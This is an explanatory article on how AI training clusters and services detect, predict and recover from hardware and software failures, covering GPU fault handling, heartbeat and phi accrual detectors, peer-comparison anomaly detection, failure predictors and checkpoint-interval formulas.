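# Self-Recovery and Failure Prediction in AI Systems Without Human Intervention

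## What does it mean for an AI system to recover from its own failures?

Self-recovery is a computer system's ability to return to correct operation after something goes wrong, without human intervention. Failure prediction means warning of a failure early enough to prevent it or prepare for it. Engineers worked on both long before today's AI. AI has made this work more urgent, partly because training a large model takes weeks on thousands of processors, and a fault in one can halt the rest.

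The Chinese company ByteDance trains its large language models (LLMs) on clusters of GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built to resume training without an operator when a GPU becomes unavailable. Monitoring software reports the machine that holds the GPU, and a controller stops the training processes and removes that machine from the job. A standby machine, already checked and loaded with the right software, wakes from a low-power state and replaces it. The job then resumes from its latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and its training state.

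The training job has recovered even though the GPU is still broken, so describing recovery requires exact terms that distinguish the job from the GPU.

### Faults, errors and failures

The usual vocabulary comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which defines a system's service as the behaviour its users perceive. A failure is an event in which that service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the known or supposed cause of the error. For example, a defective memory cell in a GPU is a fault, which lies dormant until a program uses the cell. The wrong number then stored there is an error. Many errors don't cause a failure, because the program overwrites the number or never needs it. If the number reaches the GPU's output, the GPU has failed.

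By the same definitions, a component's failure is a fault in the larger system that contains it, and that system may or may not fail as a result. At ByteDance the GPU failed, and the job also failed for a while because it delivered no training. The job recovered when it returned to correct service, which Avižienis and colleagues call service restoration. Removing the fault is a separate task, which a person may do days later. "Without human intervention" nearly always refers only to the restoration.

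Avižienis and colleagues measure failure against a system's purpose rather than its written specification, because the specification may itself be wrong. They accept that people may therefore dispute whether a system has failed. This matters more for AI than it did for the systems of 2004. The possibility of dispute hardly matters for a GPU, because a multiplication is either right or wrong. But nobody has a full specification for a language model that gives advice, and automatic recovery is hard to build when people can disagree about whether a given answer was a failure.

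Components also fail in different ways. A fail-stop component stops working altogether, while a fail-slow component keeps running but slowly. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by Lablup, which supplies the cluster's scheduling software, records both kinds of failure in a 504-GPU cluster that was training a Korean language model. On 20 October 2025, after 157.6 hours of training, a server lost contact with one of its GPUs, and the number of runnable processes on that server dropped to zero. The report also records several fail-slow cases, including the servers gpu074 and gpu119. Because every machine in a training job waits for the others at each step, one slow server holds back all of them. Fail-slow servers may not produce an error code, and the operators found these only by noticing that some training sessions ran slower than others.

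Silent failures are worse. In silent data corruption, hardware returns a wrong result and reports no error. Wan and colleagues found a GPU fault that corrupted calculations intermittently and only for certain types of data, so ordinary diagnostics could not reproduce it. One machine's corrupted gradient (the correction it contributes to the model at each step) can enter the shared update and reach every other machine. Older literature can use "silent" differently. Avižienis and colleagues use "silent failure" for a fail-stop case in which a component delivers nothing at all, and call a failure that comes without warning an "unsignalled failure".

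### Four levels of failure

AI systems fail at four levels, and all the examples so far belong to the lowest, the hardware and the cluster. The next level is the deployed model, the trained network that answers users or steers a machine. It fails by producing bad outputs. For example, a vehicle's vision model might miss a cyclist in heavy rain even though every chip is working as designed. Restarting the model would not help, so recovery usually means a fallback to a simpler, safer mode of operation, such as slowing down and pulling over.

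Recovery can also take place one level above the model, in the task of an LLM agent, which is a language model that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools and reading the results. An agent may edit the wrong file at its third step and then take ten more steps that depend on that edit. To recover, it has to find the mistake, go back, and deal with whatever it has already changed. It can probably restore an earlier version of the file, but it cannot take back an email it sent in the meantime.

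The last level is the service an agent operates, for example a shop's payment system that it must keep running. The agent may be working correctly while the payment system is down. Recovery then means remediation, an action meant to restore service, such as a restart or a rollback (a return to an earlier version of the code or configuration).

The levels connect as Avižienis and colleagues describe for components, where a failure in one system becomes an external fault in any system that depends on it. In principle, corrupted arithmetic could damage a model's weights, the damaged model could misread a log, and the agent built on it could shut down a healthy server. Mostly, each level has plenty of faults of its own, but the connection means that a repair at one level can miss the cause at another. Restarting the server brings it back, but the agent still uses the damaged model and may shut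 it down again.

### Who repairs whom

People use "self-healing" both for an AI system that recovers from its own faults and for an AI agent that repairs some other system. In the ByteDance case, the system that recovers is an AI, but its controller is conventional software that follows rules and runs tests. In other work, an AI repairs an ordinary cloud service. Fotia, Gaeta and colleagues (2026) reviewed this second kind of work in *Artificial Intelligence for High-Availability Systems*, keeping 42 studies from an initial 5,800 records. They found that a significant portion of the literature lacked large-scale validation, real-world deployment or standard benchmarks. Their search covered 2015 to 2025 and looked for machine learning in general, so the review is weak evidence about the LLM agents of late 2026.

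Avižienis and colleagues made a similar distinction twenty years earlier. Fault tolerance happens inside a system, while maintenance involves an external agent, which can be a repairman or a piece of test equipment. By that definition, an LLM agent that restarts a database is doing maintenance. They concede that the distinction depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. If the system includes both the database and the agent that repairs it, the repair counts as fault tolerance.

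A system that repairs itself depends on parts that the fault may have damaged, including the part that detects faults. A separate repairer avoids this problem, but it introduces faults of its own and needs write authority, which is permission to change a running system. The system's owners can decide how much of that authority to grant.

### The autonomic loop

Most designs for automatic repair, of either kind, derive from a programme that IBM launched in 2001. In a manifesto that October, the company argued that computing systems were becoming too complex for skilled people to install, tune and maintain. It proposed "autonomic computing", named after the autonomic nervous system, which regulates the heartbeat without conscious effort. Two IBM researchers, Kephart and Chess (2003), gave the idea its lasting form in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*. They pair a managed element, such as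 a database or a server, with an autonomic manager that runs a loop of four steps using a shared store of knowledge: monitor, analyse, plan and execute.

*Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026), a study of fast recovery for training jobs, describes the usual sequence after a job fails, which closely fits the four steps of the loop.

- Monitoring picks up that a training process has died or hung.
- Analysis identifies the affected machines and checks whether their hardware still works. Often it does, because modern GPUs can confine a memory error to a single process.
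- Planning is the choice of where to resume. A restart on the same GPUs keeps the spare machines free for other failures; if the hardware really is broken, the job has to move to a spare or wait for a repair.
- Execution starts the replacement process and restores its state, after which monitoring begins again and can catch a repair that did not work.

The shared knowledge here would include which machines have failed before, how many spares are free and where the latest checkpoint lies.

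Kephart and Chess illustrate their own version with an accounting system that installs an upgrade of five software modules. Within minutes, automatic tests find faulty output in three of them, and the system immediately reverts to the old version. A diagnostic component then analyzes the logs, identifies which of the three is at fault and sends a report to a software developer, who fixes the code. Even in this founding vision of self-management, the system restores service but still needs a person to remove the fault. Kephart and Chess also expected automation to take over gradually, first gathering information for administrators, then advising them, and only later acting on lower-level decisions.

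About a decade after IBM's proposal, Schneider, Barker and Dobson reported in *A Survey of Self-Healing Systems Frameworks* that no system had yet operated with complete autonomy. They considered recovery harder than detection. They also doubted that human intervention would ever become entirely unnecessary, since software cannot replace a failed part that has no spare. They still counted a system as self-healing if it diagnosed such a failure and passed it to an administrator.

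### Recovery-oriented computing

In the same year as IBM, a group at Berkeley and Stanford started from a different premise, that failure is normal. Brown and Patterson (2001) argued in *Embracing Failure* that designers of reliable systems had assumed that failure rates can be made negligible, that failures can be foreseen, and that maintenance goes without mistakes. None of these assumptions held for the internet services of the time. Google's cluster of about 8,000 machines lost more than one a week to memory problems alone, though each machine's yearly risk of such a failure was around 1%. Operators caused about half of failures in several of the field studies that Brown and Patterson collected. They concluded that designers should focus on fast repair, an approach they called recovery-oriented computing and meant to complement redundant hardware and careful testing.

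Brown and Patterson's approach differs from the autonomic programme most over diagnosis. The IBM loop has to analyse a failure before it acts, whereas Brown and Patterson wanted repair mechanisms that assume as little as possible about what went wrong. The simplest of these is a restart from a known good state. Lablup's cluster provides a small test of this method. Its software could automatically restart a failed training session after about ten minutes, with almost no analysis. Lablup counted 12 such chains of retries over 73 days in 2025. Four got training running again, three of them at the first retry, and one of the four recovered from a GPU memory error without an operator. The other eight failed, mostly because of software or network problems that persisted after each restart. One chain failed 30 times in a row. On these numbers, restarting without diagnosis takes little effort and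 is worth trying once or twice, but it does not replace the analysis step.

The case for fast repair rests on a formula for availability, the fraction of time that a system is up:

A = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR)

Mean time to failure (MTTF) is the average time a system runs before it fails. Mean time to repair (MTTR) is the average time from a failure until service is back.

Suppose a service runs for 100 hours on average before it fails and then takes 60 minutes to repair. Its availability is 100/101, or 99.01%, which leaves about 87 hours of downtime a year. Cutting the repair to 5 minutes raises availability to 100/(100 + 1/12), or 99.92%, and reduces downtime to a little over 7 hours a year. Keeping the 60-minute repair but making failures twelve times rarer, one for every 1,200 hours of running, gives exactly the same availability, 1,200/1,201. The results match because availability is A =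 1/(1 + MTTR/MTTF), which depends only on the ratio of mean time to repair (MTTR) to mean time to failure (MTTF).

Faster repair may be preferable even when less frequent failure would improve availability equally. Fox, in *Toward Recovery-Oriented Computing* (2002), points out that repair time is easier to check. Disk makers of the period quoted a mean time to failure of 120 years, which hardly any customer could verify, whereas anyone can time a repair. Fox also thought short outages were less harmful than long ones. eBay's 280-minute outage in April 2002 made the news. Six minutes of downtime a week would have given the same availability, but probably few people would have noticed.

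That second argument does not carry over well to AI training. A shopper who meets a six-minute outage comes back later, but a training job loses all the work since its last checkpoint every time it stops. In Lablup's data, each abnormal stop lost an average of 0.98 hours of work, and reloading took a median of another 31 minutes. Many short interruptions can therefore waste far more of a job's time than one long one, which is why training engineers prefer to measure the share of time spent on productive training (the effective training time ratio, or ETTR). Kim and colleagues consider the extreme case of a job on 131,072 GPUs, for which earlier research projects a failure about every 14 minutes. Even if each recovery took only 88 seconds, including 53 spent repeating lost work, recoveries would use up about 10.6% of the job's time.

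Human operators also limit how quickly a system can be repaired. *Recovery-Oriented Computing (ROC)*, the project's own summary page, gives 99.999% as the best availability achieved in practice, by the American public telephone system. That is about five minutes of downtime a year, which a system cannot achieve if people must take part in every operational decision. At Lablup's cluster, the median downtime was 1.9 hours when an automatic retry restored training and 3.3 hours when people did. The longest downtime with manual recovery was 53 hours, as some failures came at night or on weekends. The comparison covers only four automatic recoveries and 17 manual ones, and it somewhat favors automatic recovery because those four were by definition failures that a restart could fix.

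MTTR also includes the time it takes to detect and locate a fault. By the definitions of Avižienis and colleagues, an outage begins when the service first becomes incorrect, whether or not anyone has noticed. This adds little time when a GPU drops out of its server. But for the GPU fault at ByteDance that corrupted certain calculations, stress tests took more than eight hours to identify the faulty machines, and none could be replaced until the tests finished.

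## How does a system notice that something has failed?

Most distributed systems detect dead machines using heartbeats, short messages that every machine sends to a monitor at regular intervals. If no heartbeat arrives from a machine within a set time, called the timeout, the monitor lists that machine as suspected dead.

When a monitor stops receiving messages from a machine, the machine may have crashed or be overloaded, or the network may have delayed or lost the messages. *The ϕ Accrual Failure Detector* (Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues, 2004) describes a test in which a computer in Switzerland sent about ten heartbeat messages a second to one in Japan for a week in April 2004. Neither computer failed, but about 0.4% of the 5.8 million heartbeats never arrived, and the longest run of losses lasted about two minutes. A monitor with a one-minute timeout would have reported three times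 that week that the Swiss computer had failed.

### Completeness and accuracy

Failure detectors are usually described by their completeness and accuracy, two properties defined in Chandra and Toueg's *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996). Completeness means that the detector eventually suspects every machine that crashes, and continues to suspect it. Accuracy limits false suspicions, and in its strictest form the detector never suspects a machine that is still running. Either property is easy to achieve alone, because a detector can be complete by suspecting every machine or accurate by suspecting none.

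No detector can guarantee both completeness (eventually suspecting every crashed machine) and accuracy (never suspecting a healthy one) if message delays have no upper limit. Completeness requires the monitor to suspect a silent machine after some finite wait, say 30 seconds. If the network holds back a healthy machine's messages for 31 seconds, the monitor has the same information at 30 seconds as it would after a crash, so it must suspect the healthy machine too. A longer timeout doesn't solve this, because the delay can always be longer still.

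Chandra and Toueg therefore settle for a detector that eventually stops making mistakes. In their example, when a monitor receives a message from a suspected machine, it removes the machine from its list of suspects and lengthens that machine's timeout. If delays have a limit, even an unknown one, the timeout eventually exceeds it. Delays in real networks have no guaranteed permanent limit, but the mistakes only need to stop for long enough to let the system finish its task.

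Automatic failover, which switches work from a machine judged faulty to a spare, will therefore sometimes replace a machine that is still running. If the old machine carries on, both may write to the same data. Chandra and Toueg treat a suspicion as a hint. Their algorithms let machines agree on a decision, and a false suspicion can delay that decision but cannot make two machines decide differently. If the detector is only guaranteed to stop making mistakes eventually, more than half of the machines must keep working. Isis, an earlier toolkit for distributed programs, instead excluded every process its detector suspected, even if it had not crashed. Each mistake removed a working process, so Isis needed cautious timeouts of more than ten seconds. ByteDance's controller is closer to Isis because it removes suspect machines from the training job.

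### The phi accrual detector

A fixed timeout imposes the same compromise between speed and false alarms on every program that relies on the detector. Hayashibara and colleagues' detector instead outputs a level of suspicion, φ, and each program chooses the level at which it acts. The calculation has four steps:

1. The monitor stores the arrival times of recent heartbeats, usually the last 1,000 in their experiments.
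2. It calculates the mean and standard deviation of the intervals between arrivals, and assumes that the intervals follow a normal distribution.
3. From that distribution and the time *t* since the last heartbeat, it calculates P_later(*t*), the probability that a heartbeat arrives more than *t* after the one before it.
4. It outputs φ = −log10 P_later(*t*).

At a φ of 1, there is a 10% chance that a healthy machine's heartbeat would be this late. The chance falls to 1% at a φ of 2 and 0.1% at a φ of 3. These figures don't account for how often machines crash. φ adapts to the network, rising quickly after a short delay if heartbeats usually arrive on time and more slowly if they are erratic.

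Over the week-long experiment, the intervals had a mean of 103.9 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 104.1. Putting these figures into the formula gives the following choices.

| Threshold for φ | Silence before suspicion | Chance that a heartbeat is later than this | Expected time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 237 ms | 10% | 1 second |
| 2 | 346 ms | 1% | 10 seconds |
| 3 | 426 ms | 0.1% | 1.7 minutes |
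| 8 | 688 ms | 0.000001% | 120 days |

A heartbeat also took about 142 milliseconds to reach Japan, which adds to the detection time in every row. A threshold of 3 may be good enough if a false alarm only sends the next small task to another machine. But if a false alarm restarts a training job on thousands of GPUs, one every 1.7 minutes would be far too many, and raising the threshold to 8 adds only another quarter of a second to the detection time.

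The last row is far too optimistic because lost messages don't follow a normal distribution. The week included 48 silences of more than three seconds, in each of which at least 34 heartbeats in a row were lost. With a wait of 688 milliseconds, each silence would have caused a false alarm. A program that takes drastic action when it suspects a failure therefore needs a timeout based on the longest silences its network produces, and the formula can't calculate that timeout from a short history with few lost messages.

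Software that uses the detector often adds its own safeguards. *Phi Accrual Failure Detector*, a documentation page for the distributed data platform Hazelcast, shows a threshold of 10 and a minimum standard deviation of 100 milliseconds. The minimum prevents a slight delay from raising an alarm when earlier heartbeats arrived at very regular intervals. Detection time depends on more than the threshold. In the database Cassandra, detecting a failure takes 10 to 15 seconds in practice, even with a threshold of only 5, according to *Suspicion Mechanisms in Cassandra*, a University of Illinois lecture slide.

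Hayashibara and colleagues also suggest using several thresholds of suspicion for one machine. At a low level, a program that hands out jobs stops sending new ones to the suspect worker. At a moderate level, it gives the worker's unfinished jobs to others, and it removes the worker only at a high level. Pausing new jobs does little harm and is easy to reverse, so it can come early, when the suspicion is often wrong.

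### Health checks that test the wrong thing

A heartbeat proves only that the part of a machine that sends it is working. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes virtual machines on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, that lost their network connections, for instance through a driver bug. Their heartbeats kept arriving because they took a local route through the host computer, so recovery did not start until a customer reported the problem. Huang and colleagues define a gray failure as one where the system appears unhealthy to at least one application but healthy to its own monitor. In their experience, gray failures cause most cloud incidents, though they give no count.

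The opposite mistake occurred during the Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage in October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* records increased connection errors at some network load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, from 5:30 AM to 2:09 PM on 20 October. According to *How a DNS Glitch Triggered a Global AWS Outage, an In-Depth Analysis* (2025), the health-checking system was bringing new servers online before the network had finished configuring them. Healthy servers failed their checks, and the system repeatedly removed them from service and put them back.

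Health checks differ in how much they test. AWS's *Choosing the right health check with Elastic Load Balancing* distinguishes liveness checks, which test whether a server responds at all, from shallow checks of the server itself and deep checks that include the services it depends on. Deep checks catch more failures, but a healthy server can fail one because of a problem in another service. Cloudsoft's *Consequences of bad health checks in AWS Application Load Balancer* describes a website whose health check needed a response from the database. Under heavy load the database became slow, the checks timed out, and the load balancer removed healthy application servers. The site went down for a few minutes, the load on the database fell to zero, the checks passed again, and the cycle repeated. The site alerted an engineer only after 15 minutes of downtime, so these shorter outages triggered no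 alert.

As a partial defence, AWS's load balancers ignore the results and send traffic to every server if all of them fail their checks at the same time, as AWS's *Health checks for Application Load Balancer target groups* explains. This makes sense because a shared cause or a faulty check is more likely than every server breaking separately. It probably wouldn't have been enough for Cloudsoft's website, where a second system was replacing the servers because of the same failed checks.

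An end-to-end check can detect a gray failure by testing the service the way a user would. An online shop, for example, might place a test order every minute. Huang and colleagues recommend probes that approximate what applications experience, such as regular measurements of how long messages between servers take. They also note that frequent probes put more load on a system that may already be struggling, and that a cloud provider can't imitate every customer's use of it. A failed probe also doesn't locate the fault. If packets disappear at random, users can tell that the network is bad, but finding the responsible switch may take statistics from probes between many machines.

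For automatic repair, it therefore seems best to use end-to-end checks to detect failures and narrower checks to decide which machine to remove. Even a good end-to-end check of a language model may only show that an answer came back in time, so output monitoring is needed to judge the answer's quality.

### Comparison with peers

A fail-slow machine can pass all these checks. Detecting it requires a reference for how fast the machine should run, and the easiest reference is another machine doing the same work. Peer comparison also helps where some errors are normal. Customers of Lambda, AWS's service for running small programs, often upload broken code, so an error there is weak evidence that Lambda itself has failed. AWS's *Failure detection using outlier detection* recommends looking for one availability zone, an isolated part of a cloud region, with significantly more errors than the others.

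Comparing machines with each other is only fair if they are similar and do roughly the same thing, according to *Amazon Builders Library in focus 6 implementing health checks*, Lumigo's summary of Amazon's engineering advice. Large training jobs meet these conditions unusually well because engineers divide the work evenly among identical machines. *Minder* (Deng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes a peer-comparison system that ByteDance had used for over a year. In one example, a 128-machine job slowed down for 40 minutes because the internal link to one machine's network card had degraded. That machine began sending far more packets asking others to pause, which made it stand out clearly.

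The slow machine would have been much harder to find from network throughput, which fell from 6.5 to 4.9 gigabits per second across the whole job because that machine held up all the others. Peer comparison misses faults that degrade every machine together, because none of them is an outlier. Deng and colleagues report the same difficulty when a network switch reboots. In their environment, a reboot disconnects 32 of 600 machines and affects the rest within milliseconds, while Minder's data has only one reading per second. Minder did find two slow machines in a test with four machines and millisecond readings. ByteDance doesn't routinely collect such detailed data because of the overhead, and relies on a separate alarm for switches.

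A monitor can cover part of the blind spot by also comparing the job's current speed with its past speed, which would reveal a slowdown but not its source. Engineers also apply peer comparison to stack traces, which list the functions each process is currently running.

### Learned anomaly detection

Simple rules for spotting outliers need a definition of normal, which varies between jobs. In an example from Deng and colleagues, a GPU temperature of 70 °C is abnormal at a clock frequency of 1,350 MHz but normal at 1,800 MHz. No single metric reveals every fault, either. GPU memory errors showed up in processor usage in 80% of cases, but a degraded internal link never did.

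Minder trains a small neural network for each metric to reproduce ordinary readings, which filters out noise. It then adds up the distances between each machine's filtered readings and those of every other machine, and picks the machine with the largest total. If that total passes a threshold and the same machine stands out for four minutes, Minder raises an alert, and ByteDance's software replaces the machine. The networks learn without labelled examples of faults, so Minder can in principle detect new kinds of fault.

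Deng and colleagues evaluated Minder on 150 real faults collected over nine months. Its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, was 0.904, and its recall, the share of faults it detects, was 0.883. A standard statistical method had a precision of 0.788 and a recall of 0.767. Adding more metrics raised Minder's recall but lowered its precision.

These are good results for production data, but they overstate Minder's performance in some ways. The set contains only faults where engineers could later confirm which machine was to blame. Deng and colleagues also count an alert that names the wrong machine during a real fault as a missed fault, not a false alarm. Such errors lower recall but not precision, so the 0.904 precision doesn't show how often Minder removes a healthy machine. The reported reaction time of 3.6 seconds covers only fetching and processing the data. With the four-minute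 rule and a check every eight minutes, an alert could come from four to about twelve minutes after the fault begins. That is still much faster than engineers, who took over half an hour on average.

Precision also depends on how rare faults are. ByteDance's training jobs average two faults a day, and checking every eight minutes means 180 checks a day. To keep a precision of 0.904 in daily use, Minder could raise only about one false alarm in 960 checks. If 1% of checks produced a false alarm, about half of alerts would be wrong.

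Other systems look for anomalies in logs, the text messages that software writes as it runs. Alongside Minder, ByteDance uses automatic text analysis to find GPU errors. Log messages can identify a fault directly, but Deng and colleagues point out that logs omit measurements such as GPU power and temperature, and that useful lines are hard to find among routine warnings.

Much of the research on learned detectors has weaker evidence behind it than Minder does. In *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, a survey of AI for running online services, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) grade studies by how they were tested. In their view, a benchmark, even one with deliberately injected faults, shows which method is more accurate on that data, but not how a method behaves when failures arise naturally. Replaying past production incidents is more realistic but still benefits from hindsight.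 Only a controlled comparison in a live system can show that a detector improves recovery, and Deng and colleagues did not run one.

Even an accurate detector can flag the wrong component, because a fault's symptoms often appear in other parts of the system. Zhao and colleagues describe a new release of a payment service that gradually fills its memory. Payments slow down, the checkout service retries them, and the extra traffic slows everything further. In cases like this, the component with the most abnormal readings may only be affected by the fault, and restarting it would leave the faulty release running.

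## Can failures be predicted early enough to act on?

Unlike a detector, which reacts to a fault that is already doing damage, a predictor has to give its warning before the failure. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes a server in Microsoft's Azure cloud that a predictor gave a 70% chance of failing soon. Azure took no action, and even placed a new virtual machine on the server. The server crashed 31 hours after the warning and took 17 virtual machines offline. A reboot failed, and Azure recreated the virtual machines on another server 74 minutes after the crash. With more than a day's notice, it could probably have moved most of them while they were still running (live migration).

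### Lead time, precision and recall

Online failure prediction uses a running system's monitoring data to identify situations that will probably develop into a failure (Salfner, 2012, *Proactive Fault Management*, a lecture that draws on his survey with Lenk and Malek). A useful prediction also includes when the failure should occur, usually given as a lead time and a prediction window. For example, a warning at noon with a two-hour lead time and a six-hour window means that the failure should come between 2 pm and 8 pm.

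In *Measuring lead times for failure prediction*, Cerveira, Domingos and colleagues (2021) measure lead time from the fault to the failure, rather than from the warning, and point out that it must be long enough for both the prediction and the preventive action. If a disk fault brings down a server within ten minutes and moving the server's work elsewhere takes fifteen, even an instant, correct prediction comes too late.

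A predictor's precision and recall depend partly on the length of its prediction window, so they are comparable only between predictors with similar windows. For example, a warning that a server will fail within the next twenty years is almost always correct, but it is little help in deciding when to act.

As with Minder's alerts, the rarity of failures makes high precision hard to achieve. Suppose 10 machines in a fleet of 10,000 fail each day, and a predictor that checks every machine daily catches 80% of failures but wrongly flags 1% of healthy machines. It would correctly warn of 8 failures and flag about 100 healthy machines, so only 8 of its 108 warnings would be right, a precision of about 7%. Raising recall to 100% would increase precision to only 9%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% instead would increase it to 44%.

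### When a warning is worth acting on

Whether a precision of 7% is too low depends on the costs. Suppose a preventive action costs *c* every time, and avoids a loss *L* if the warning is right. With a precision of *p*, the average gain from acting on a warning is *pL* − *c*. Acting therefore pays when

pL > c, or equivalently L > c/p

At a precision of 7.4% (8 correct predictions out of 108), acting on every prediction is worthwhile only if the loss avoided by each correct one is more than 13.5 times the cost of each action. At 80% precision, the avoided loss only has to be more than 1.25 times that cost.

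Suppose every warning in the fleet of 10,000 machines triggers a restart that takes a machine down for 5 minutes, and each failure would have taken it down for 60. The 108 restarts cause 540 minutes of downtime a day and prevent at most 480, so the predictor would increase total downtime. Salfner makes the same point more generally, noting that frequent wrong predictions can reduce availability.

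*L* also includes only the loss that the action avoids, which can be much less than the total loss from the failure. Microsoft tried to protect servers with disk-controller errors through a soft reboot, which reloads the host's operating system while preserving its virtual machines. Levy and colleagues report that attempts on all 51 servers failed because the servers did not pass some preliminary checks. Acting on the predictions in this way therefore avoided no loss, however good the predictions were.

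Some responses do so little harm after a false alarm that they suit even an unreliable predictor. Salfner distinguishes actions that avoid downtime from those that shorten it. For instance, an operator could respond to a warning by loading software onto a standby machine, which would shorten the repair but not prevent the failure. A false alarm would then only use some of the standby's capacity. However, the inequality uses averages, so it can't alone determine when software should act without a person, since a rare mistake might do serious harm.

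### How often to save a checkpoint

Training jobs already have a form of preventive action that needs no prediction, the regular checkpoint. Suppose a job saves a checkpoint after every *T* minutes of work, each save takes *C* minutes, and the mean time between failures is *μ* minutes. Saving takes up roughly *C*/*T* of the job's time. Each failure destroys *T*/2 minutes of work on average, which wastes another *T*/(2*μ*). The total is

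waste ≈ C/T + T/(2μ)

Frequent checkpoints increase the first term and infrequent ones increase the second. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives the Young/Daly interval:

T = √(2μC)

A job that fails every 167 minutes and takes one minute to save a checkpoint has a checkpoint interval of √334, or 18.3 minutes. It wastes about 10.9% of its time, not counting the time spent restarting. This failure rate is close to the one Lablup quotes for Meta's training of Llama 3 on up to 16,384 GPUs.

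Lablup also applied the formula to its own cluster, where a training run ended abnormally every 56.2 hours on average and a save took about 18 seconds during most of the training. The formula gave a best interval of 45 minutes, but Lablup saved every 134 minutes, which wasted 2.2% of the time instead of 1.3%. In the last phase, it saved every 81.5 minutes, and the waste was within 0.1 percentage points of the minimum for that phase.

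Aupy, Robert and colleagues (2013), in *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction*, worked out what a predictor changes. If it warns of a share *r* of the failures, the job can save an extra checkpoint just before each of them and lose almost no work. Only the remaining failures destroy a significant amount, and the mean time between those is *μ*/(1 − *r*). Putting this into the Young/Daly formula gives

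T ≈ √(2μC/(1 − r))

For the same job, a predictor with a recall of 0.5 lengthens the checkpoint interval to √668, or 25.8 minutes, and reduces the waste to about 7.7%. On Lablup's cluster, where failures were much rarer, an equally good predictor would reduce the waste by only another 0.4 percentage points once the checkpoint interval was set correctly.

This formula makes strong assumptions. The predictor must give the exact time of each failure, with enough notice to finish the extra checkpoint. (Aupy and colleagues count a warning that comes too late as a missed failure, which lowers *r*.) The mean time between failures must also be much longer than every other duration, and the time lost to false alarms must be negligible.

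Precision does not appear in the formula because of the last assumption. Aupy and colleagues include precision, *p*, in a fuller version. If an extra checkpoint takes *C*ₚ minutes and the predicted failure would destroy *t* minutes of work, saving is worthwhile only when *pt* > *C*ₚ. This is the earlier inequality, with *t* as the avoided loss. They prove that the best policy is to ignore predictions of failures in the first *C*ₚ/*p* minutes of an interval and act on all others.

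Suppose an extra checkpoint also takes one minute. At 80% precision, the job should ignore failures predicted for the first 1.25 minutes of an interval, and the waste is about 8.1%. At 7.4% precision, it should ignore those predicted for the first 13.5 minutes, and the waste is about 10.6%, hardly better than having no predictor.

Exact timing is probably the least realistic assumption. A companion paper, *Checkpointing strategies with prediction windows* (2013), replaces the exact time with a window in which the failure is likely to happen, and considers when a job should save more often during that window. This could work for a window of a few minutes. But a warning from a recent GPU predictor at ByteDance counts as correct if the failure follows within 48 hours, which is about 157 of the 18-minute intervals. With such a vague warning, it makes more sense to wait for the next regular checkpoint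 and then move the job off the suspect machine.

### Which GPU failures have precursors?

According to Levy and colleagues, a failure is predictable only if it is not abrupt and the deterioration leading to it appears in the monitoring data. Lablup looked for signs of such deterioration in 55 days of data from its 504 GPUs. The monitoring software collected 751 metrics from the cluster's 63 servers every 30 seconds, and about 305 of those metrics were relevant to the analysis.

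In ten of the 21 failures, an error code from the GPU's driver (an XID code) identified both the server and the time. The other eleven were three GPU hardware failures without a code, four slowdowns and four failures of unknown cause. Lablup analysed the ten and compared each failing server with the 59 healthy ones running the same job.

No metric stood out across all types of failure. Six of the ten cases involved NVLink, the connection between GPUs in the same server, and their leading signals differed, even between two failures on the same server, gpu071. Lablup concluded that a predictor would have to combine several signals. Ten failures are very few for finding the right combination among hundreds of metrics. If each metric had a 1% chance of looking abnormal on a healthy server, about three of the 305 would look abnormal at any given moment.

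Most of the signals Lablup illustrates also appeared when the failure happened, not before. When gpu071 lost its GPU, the number of interrupts its processor handled in 30 seconds fell from about 300,000 to between 70,000 and 100,000. On gpu096, a memory error coincided with slow responses from the file server and a surge of data moving from memory to storage. Lablup suspects the operating system was cleaning up after the training process died. Such signals could help a detector find the faulty server sooner, but they give no advance warning of the failure.

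The one clear precursor appeared on a GPU outside the ten, in the server gpu124. GPU memory contains spare rows that the hardware can use to replace defective ones. On this GPU, the number of rows replaced because of correctable errors rose slowly, then accelerated from around 28 October 2025. It passed 200 within a week and eventually reached 254. The driver never reported an XID error. On 17 November the operators replaced the GPU because its server no longer recognised it.

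An alert on that acceleration could have come two weeks or more before the replacement. NVIDIA, which makes the GPUs, advises that operators can ignore correctable errors because the hardware handles them. Lablup thinks a rapid increase is worth monitoring, which seems right, but a single GPU can't show how often the same pattern appears on GPUs that keep working. The whole analysis was retrospective, and Lablup did not test how many false alarms such alerts would produce. Memory counters also don't always give advance warning. On another GPU, in gpu122, the count of rows replaced because of uncorrectable errors rose just as the GPU halted.

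A server's history may be a simpler predictor. Three of Lablup's ten failures happened on gpu071 and two on gpu085, so two of the 63 servers accounted for half of the failures. Azure has used server history in a rule that flags a server after two internal processor errors within 30 days.

Some failures may not show up in monitoring data beforehand. Bidollahkhani, Nordsiek and Kunkel (2026), in *When GPUs Fail Quietly*, studied GPUs at a German computing centre that "fell off the bus", meaning that their server suddenly lost contact with them. They had complete data for five such incidents. Temperature, power and utilisation often stayed normal until the GPU disappeared, and the main signal was that its readings stopped arriving.

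Bidollahkhani and colleagues report that monitoring GPU readings together with the health of the monitoring system itself gives earlier warnings than GPU readings alone. But the centre's records gave only the day of each incident, so they used the loss of monitoring data to set the time of each disconnection. For these five incidents, the missing data is therefore evidence of faster detection, not of prediction. A server's failure history would again have been informative, because all five incidents happened on two servers.

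### Predictors in use

Microsoft's predictor, Narya, had been running in Azure for 15 months when Levy and colleagues described it in 2020. It combined 51 hand-written rules with a machine-learning model that estimated whether a server would fail within seven days. More than seven days before a failure, a server's readings looked much like those of a healthy one.

Narya's developers trained it on server failures that affected customers rather than on final disk breakdowns. A failing disk can make a server unresponsive well before the disk stops working, so a model trained to predict the final breakdown would often give its warning after customers had lost service.

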